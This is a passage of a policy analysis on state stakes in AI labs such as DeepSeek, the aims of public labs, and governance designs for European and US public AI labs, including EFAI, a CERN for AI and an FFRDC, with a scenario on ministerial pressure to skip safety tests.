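That 27 per cent is a share of the money raised, not of DeepSeek. Registration records show that the second group of investors holds 17.3 per cent of the company (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026)). If the state investors' part of that stake is proportional to the money they put in, they hold 0.27 × 17.3, or about 4.7 per cent. Adding what remains of the June stake gives roughly 5 per cent for all the state investors and about 0.4 per cent for the national fund alone.

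The Chinese state owns too little of DeepSeek to control it, about the same percentage as the stake in OpenAI that the company reportedly offered the American government in July. The Chinese holding is also spread over several state-owned firms, some of which may only want a good investment or a supplier.

The state's stake in DeepSeek could grow without anyone deciding to nationalise the company. According to Eastmoney, DeepSeek doubled the amount it was raising partly because Nvidia's chips were getting more expensive. If DeepSeek raised five more rounds of the same size relative to its value, and the state supplied 27 per cent of each, the state's share would reach about 18 per cent. Liang could still run the company if the new investors also gave up their votes.

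### Why Beijing hasn't taken over a lab

The Cairo Review warned that a Chinese lab could lose its best researchers if the government took it over. It expects the government to build a "strategic exoskeleton" around the companies instead. State-owned firms would provide more computing power, and ministries would buy AI services and test models.

The history of Wu Dao gives that warning some support, since people who could have built the next model for the state built it for companies. The Chinese government can make it hard for researchers to go abroad, and DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports in 2025. But a researcher who can't leave the country can still move to another Chinese firm, or stay at the lab and do mediocre work.

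However, a government that could already get what it wanted from the labs would also not seize them, even if it had no fear of losing researchers. Both explanations predict the close supervision, increased state funding and lack of seizures that we see. We could tell them apart only if a lab defied the government on something important. If Beijing still didn't seize the lab, the fear of losing researchers would look like a real restraint.

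The Cairo Review lists several events that might lead Beijing to go further:

- a company becomes indispensable and resists official guidance
- a model causes a serious security or political incident
- a war over Taiwan or new sanctions threaten the supply of computing power
- an American lab makes a dangerous breakthrough while China still depends on private firms
- Chinese labs come to rely on foreign computers or foreign money

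Even then, it expects tighter licensing and direct instructions to come before any change of ownership. It also warns that supervision could gradually become heavy enough to drive away talent and discourage experiments. China would then suffer much of the damage of nationalisation even though its labs remained private.

### Judging public labs by their own aims

Public labs usually aim for some mix of openness, local languages, lawful data and independence from foreign companies, so the people who run them would say that a ranking of the most capable models measures the wrong thing. For example, the Dutch economics ministry has funded a model called GPT-NL since 2023 and wants it to be reliable, transparent, reciprocal and sovereign, according to *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026).

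State-run labs have done best on openness. MBZUAI has published K2-Horizon's training data, code, logs and 380 intermediate versions, so other researchers can study how a model's abilities develop during training. Most Chinese firms publish only the finished model, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't let anyone download their leading models. Eric Xing, the institute's founder, said that openness and competitive performance "are not mutually exclusive" (The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). Cornelißen found that the promised data were still missing a day after the launch, but they had appeared by November.

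Public computers have also helped people outside the state labs, though no ranking of state labs would count that as a success for the state. Volunteers at LAION, a German non-profit, used public supercomputers in Germany and Italy to train open models that link pictures with words. Tan and colleagues credit public projects like this with prompting much later work, including the image generator Stable Diffusion.

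A published model is of little use to a school or small firm without the computers to run it. Tan and colleagues therefore want governments to pay for running and updating models as well as training them. They also think open models are often less safe than closed ones, because safety testing needs steady funding and many open projects don't have it.

The record on languages is harder to judge. The Swiss team trained Apertus on more than 1,000 languages, which few companies would have a commercial reason to do. But the leading private models are already good in widely spoken languages, and a model can produce fluent text in a language and still be worse at the task. For example, a Spanish doctor would probably get a better answer in Spanish from a frontier model than from ALIA.

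AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch in 2023, but later versions build on open models from Meta, Google or Alibaba, with further training in Southeast Asian languages. This gives a small country most of the abilities of a large company's models at a tiny fraction of the cost. However, these companies can stop publishing their models or change the terms. A few fully open models from public labs would give Singapore an alternative.

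Apertus has the strongest claim to have used lawful data. Its developers left out websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their text, even where the text dated from before the request. Anthropic, by contrast, agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Researchers at the Swiss universities found that respecting websites' requests hardly affected a model's general knowledge, though it did more harm in specialised fields such as medicine.

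Independence may turn out to be the most practical of these aims. When the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models in June 2026, British users, like everyone else, lost access to them for 19 days. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that Britain can't buy guaranteed access to American models, however much it spends at home. A public model running on British computers would have kept working during the withdrawal. It would have been a worse model, but a hospital or a tax office might reasonably accept that if no foreign government could switch it off.

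## Can a lab combine public control with the freedom of a private employer?

On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched a public AI lab, partly to depend less on American and Chinese models. They want it to serve a public purpose but compete with companies for researchers. Several other proposals have similar aims, and the table shows who would make the main decisions under each. Only the European lab and a German competition have moved beyond the proposal stage.

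| Design | Owner | Who hires, and how they set pay | Who picks the projects | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Initiative | A consortium that governments control | The consortium, under its own rules | The director, within plans its members approve | Its members |
| CERN for AI, as an EU joint undertaking | The EU and its partners | The undertaking, normally on EU pay scales | A governing board | EU governments |
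| One merged frontier lab | Several governments, perhaps with companies | The lab, under rules nobody has settled | A joint board, presumably | Its members, by agreement |
| "Airbus for AI" | Governments and private shareholders | The company, at market rates | Its managers and board | Its shareholders or creditors |
| US national AI laboratory, as an FFRDC | The operator, though the government may own the equipment | The operator, within limits on what the government will repay | The operator and the agency together | The agency |
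| German competition for new labs | Founders and investors | Each company, at market rates | Each company | Its owners, though the state can stop paying |

### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) will be a non-profit lab committed to open science. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission, according to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office. They want it to take on projects that are too slow for venture capital and need more computing power and engineering than universities have. It is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

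EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that EU law has offered since 2023 for projects shared by at least three member states. An EDIC's assembly of members appoints a director. Companies can join, but member states must hold a majority of the votes. The governments still have to set up the consortium, and the Commission has promised to speed up its approval.

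Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, and AMD, an American chipmaker. The starting budget is a little over €1 billion, so companies may supply most of the cash even though governments control the votes. EFAI's director will have to consider that these companies could refuse to renew their funding.

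The governments' side is less settled. They plan to provide 100 million hours of computing time a year for five years, but Paperjam's *IA* reports that each country has yet to fix its exact commitment. In February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described the lab's location and leadership as undecided. By the launch, the lab had an advisory committee that includes Piotr Sankowski, head of Poland's IDEAS Research Institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

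EFAI seems to have grown out of an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission. *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, quotes that plan's promise of "competitive salaries" and "scientific freedom". An EDIC doesn't have to pay its staff like EU officials, so EFAI's members could choose to offer competitive salaries. But if EFAI spent all its private money, €160 million a year, on staff, it could afford only about 140 people at Anthropic's average cost per employee.

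The lab might not have to pay that much. Its planners' early priorities included reinforcement learning, AI for robots, and world models, which predict how an environment will change. Much of this is early-stage work, and in Aghion and colleagues' model, a lab can offer researchers freedom in place of some pay for such work.

### How much computing power is 100 million hours?

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million chip-hours equals about 11,400 chips running all year. McNeil (2026) reported in July, in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, that the EU wants companies to build seven "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. xAI's Colossus had about 200,000 chips in early 2025, or 17 times EFAI's equivalent, and the leading private clusters have grown since.

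This is plenty for research and for medium-sized models. The Swiss team needed about 6 million chip-hours to train Apertus, so EFAI could train a similar model every three weeks. But xAI used about 80 times as much computation for Grok 4. On chips as fast as the Swiss ones, that would take roughly 480 million chip-hours, nearly all of EFAI's allowance for five years. Newer chips would shorten the job considerably, but EFAI still couldn't train models of that size as often as private labs do.

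The computing time may nonetheless be worth more than the companies' cash. If an hour on one chip costs €2 to rent, the governments would be contributing €200 million a year, compared with €160 million from the private partners. Their contribution would be less flexible, because EFAI couldn't use spare chip-hours to pay a researcher.

### Sharing control among seven governments

CFG thinks that being a non-profit protects a lab from the pressure to "release or perish", and that such a lab should avoid deciding everything by consensus. Fewer vetoes would make the lab faster, but would also make it easier for one government to push through a bad idea.

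Suppose one of seven member governments makes a proposal, and each of the other six independently supports it nine times in ten if it is sensible and three times in ten if it is reckless.

| Votes needed | Chance that a sensible proposal passes | Chance that a reckless proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 99.9% | 26% |
| 5 of 7 | 98% | 7% |
| All 7 | 53% | Under 0.1% |

With these numbers, requiring five votes seems a good compromise, since it blocks most reckless proposals and hardly any sensible ones. But real governments influence one another. If all seven feared the same foreign rival, they might support the same reckless release, and then even a unanimity rule would give little protection.

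EFAI's members also want it to produce new European companies, and the earlier plan included handing projects over once private investors were ready to pay for them. A researcher who left with her whole team to found a company might therefore count as a success, much as Beijing gained several strong firms from the people who built Wu Dao. EFAI should track those departures separately from people who leave for OpenAI. Either kind could still ruin a project the lab wanted to finish itself.

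### A CERN for AI

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a lab that would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over the first three years, about thirty times EFAI's starting budget. The lab would be a joint undertaking, a kind of body the EU can set up under its treaties for shared research. Countries could have different levels of membership, so the lab could admit more partners later and still protect sensitive technology.

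CFG thinks this legal form would let the lab act like a start-up and still be accountable, but that looks doubtful on pay. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys Europe's shared supercomputers, employs its staff under the EU's ordinary staff rules, and basic pay under those rules reaches roughly €300,000 a year only at the very top. An AI lab would need an exception, or another organisation to employ its researchers.

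The Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment near Oxford, ran into trouble with the second approach. Its British staff worked for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, while colleagues from other countries had European contracts and earned much more. The British staff went to court, and in 1996 European judges ruled that the difference was no longer justified. A CERN for AI that borrowed researchers from national institutes could easily face the same dispute.

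The original CERN has more independence because it has its own treaty. It sets its own pay scales, and the treaty forbids its director and staff to take instructions from any government, including their own. Its member states can still decide together what it does. The drawback is that a treaty takes time. Twelve countries signed CERN's in July 1953, and it took effect about fifteen months later. A modern AI lab would release several models in that time.

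Europe could instead spend its money on guaranteed access to foreign frontier models. This would cost far less than developing its own (Anthropic alone spent nearly $9 billion on computing in half a year), and European users would get better models sooner. But Anthropic couldn't have kept a promise of access in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to shut foreigners out. The US government would have to guarantee access too, and a later president might ignore the guarantee.

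If Europe can't afford both, buying access looks better for most everyday uses. A lab as small as EFAI costs little enough that Europe could have one as well. It would give Europe some people who knew how to start building a frontier model, though it wouldn't replace one that was withdrawn.

### One merged lab

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, has proposed a more ambitious kind of CERN for AI. Many countries and companies would pool their resources in a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, to develop AI safely and in the interest of the whole world.

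A merger on this scale would make it easier to keep researchers because few other employers would be left that could offer them frontier work. The lab could therefore pay them less. In a similar case, the US Justice Department in 2010 accused Apple, Google and other technology companies of agreeing not to recruit one another's employees. Four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle claims that such agreements had held down engineers' pay.

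The merged lab would also have less reason to hurry, because it would have absorbed its rivals. That is the best argument for Brundage's plan, since a race gives both public and private owners a reason to skip safety work. But the plan would reduce this pressure only if nearly everyone joined. If China or a large American company stayed out, the members would still be racing, and they would have given up the variety of employers that lets a researcher leave one lab over a safety dispute and continue her work at another.

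### An Airbus for AI

People who call for an "Airbus for AI" want several governments to back a company that can compete with the leading American companies, as European governments did with aircraft. Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership between national manufacturers and later became a single listed company. France, Germany and Spain together own about a quarter of it. The company employs its own staff and can give them shares, and since a reform in 2013 the governments have had no right to choose its directors.

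This design gives the lab more freedom over pay than any other in which the state remains an owner, but it gives up much of the public control. A board that answers mostly to private shareholders has to consider their profits, so an AI version of Airbus could make the same decisions as any other private lab. The founding governments could keep a right to block certain releases, but private investors would then probably pay less for their shares.

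Airbus also had trouble when governments wanted the work divided among their countries. In 2006 it announced long delays to its A380 airliner. The wiring didn't fit because engineers in Germany and France had been using different versions of the same design software. An AI lab that put its data team in one country and its training team in another to please both governments could have similar problems, though software is easier to change than an aircraft.

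### A laboratory run under contract

The Federation of American Scientists wants the US government to set up a national AI laboratory as a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), so that an outside organisation could run it without following civil-service pay rules. The federation mainly intends the laboratory for testing and measurement.

The sponsoring agency and the operator sign an agreement that lasts at most five years. Before renewing it, the agency reviews whether it still needs the laboratory. Five years is longer than most politicians' plans and gives researchers some security, but the agency controls the budget throughout. Safety problems continued at Los Alamos under three different operators, so such a contract doesn't guarantee a good safety culture.

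Under federal rules, an FFRDC also shouldn't use its privileged access to government information and facilities to compete with private companies. This restriction suits a body that tests other people's models, because companies might not show their unreleased work to a competitor. But it would make an FFRDC an awkward choice for Klein's public option, which is meant to compete with private companies. Congress could write a different rule, or the government could use an FFRDC for the tests and a state-owned company for the public option.

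### Paying private teams

Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, SPRIND, is trying to create new labs without owning them. It has €125 million for a 24-month competition among up to ten teams, according to the OECD. Each team can receive up to €27 million in stages, plus computing time, and the agency takes no shares. Up to three winners would then try to raise about €1 billion each.

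SPRIND can't afford to give every team the maximum of €27 million, since that would cost €270 million. If three teams got the maximum, the other seven would have about €6 million each. The agency therefore has to choose who gets the next payment, which gives it some control while the competition lasts.

SPRIND's control mostly ends with the payments. A winner that raised €1 billion would answer to its investors, and the state would hold no votes and receive no dividends. This is a cheap way to create new private labs, but the funding terms would not stop a winner from moving to California or selling itself to Google. SPRIND could have asked for a right to block a sale, though the best teams might then have looked for money elsewhere.

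### A rival's offer and a minister's deadline

Suppose each of these labs plans to release a model in June, after its safety tests. In May, a science minister demands that the lab release it within three weeks, in time for a summit. Also in May, a private company offers the senior researcher who runs the tests €3 million a year, ten times what she earns, and gives her ten days to reply.

| Design | Could the lab match the offer? | Could the lab refuse the minister? |
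|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Initiative | Yes, if its members allow it and it has the cash | Yes, unless the minister persuades enough other members |
| CERN for AI, as an EU joint undertaking | No, under the usual EU staff rules | Yes, unless the minister persuades enough of the governing board |
| One merged frontier lab | It might not need to, since few rivals would be left | Probably, if its treaty resembled CERN's |
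| "Airbus for AI" | Yes, partly with shares | Yes, though the minister's government may be a big customer |
| US national AI laboratory, as an FFRDC | Only with an exception, or with money from elsewhere | The operator could object, but might lose the contract |
| German competition for new labs | Yes, if its investors agree | Yes, though it might worry about its next payment |

An ordinary government agency would usually fail both parts of the test. Its pay scale would rule out the raise, and its director would have to obey any lawful order.

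If EFAI's assembly met four times a year and had to approve every exceptional salary, the researcher would have accepted the outside offer before the assembly voted on whether to match it. The director would need a fund to spend without the assembly's approval. Even €10 million a year would cover only three raises of this size, and more staff would seek outside offers once they learned that the lab matched them.

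Employment law could help a European lab here. Senior staff in France commonly have to give three months' notice, whereas most American employees can leave the same day. If EFAI were in France, the researcher would probably still be working there when the minister's deadline arrived. She could finish the tests or train a successor, though she may not look very hard for problems if she has given up on the lab.

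Whether she leaves may also depend on how the director answers the minister. She might turn down €3 million if the lab takes her tests seriously, or leave despite a raise if the director cuts them short. If nobody else can finish the tests, the director can also use her offer to argue to the minister that forcing an early release would drive away the person the lab most needs. This argument works only once or twice, and not at all if the minister is happy to release the model untested.

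### Making an order public

The Bank of England combines public ownership with considerable independence. The government has owned it since 1946, but the bank hires its own staff outside the civil service, and since 1997 its own committee has set interest rates. The Treasury can overrule the committee in extreme economic circumstances, but it must put the order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it. No government used that power in its first 25 years.

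A state-run AI lab could have a similar rule for releases. A minister who wanted to skip a safety test would have to give the order in writing, publish it, and get parliamentary approval within a month. Elected politicians would still make the final decision, but they would have to take responsibility for it in public. Some models would be too secret for a public order. For those, a committee of legislators with security clearance would have to approve the order, which is a weaker check.

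Central banks have two advantages that an AI lab would lack. The Bank of England has an inflation target, so everyone can see roughly how well it is doing, and it has its own income, so it doesn't rely on a yearly grant. An AI lab with several goals would find it harder to show that a minister was interfering with its job, and if it needed a new grant every year, it could lose its funding for refusing the minister's demands.

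EFAI's five years of private funding would give it some protection of this kind, at least against governments. Its founders could also add a release rule while they are still setting up the consortium. For example, they could require five of the seven governments to vote publicly before anyone could order the director to release a model whose tests weren't finished.
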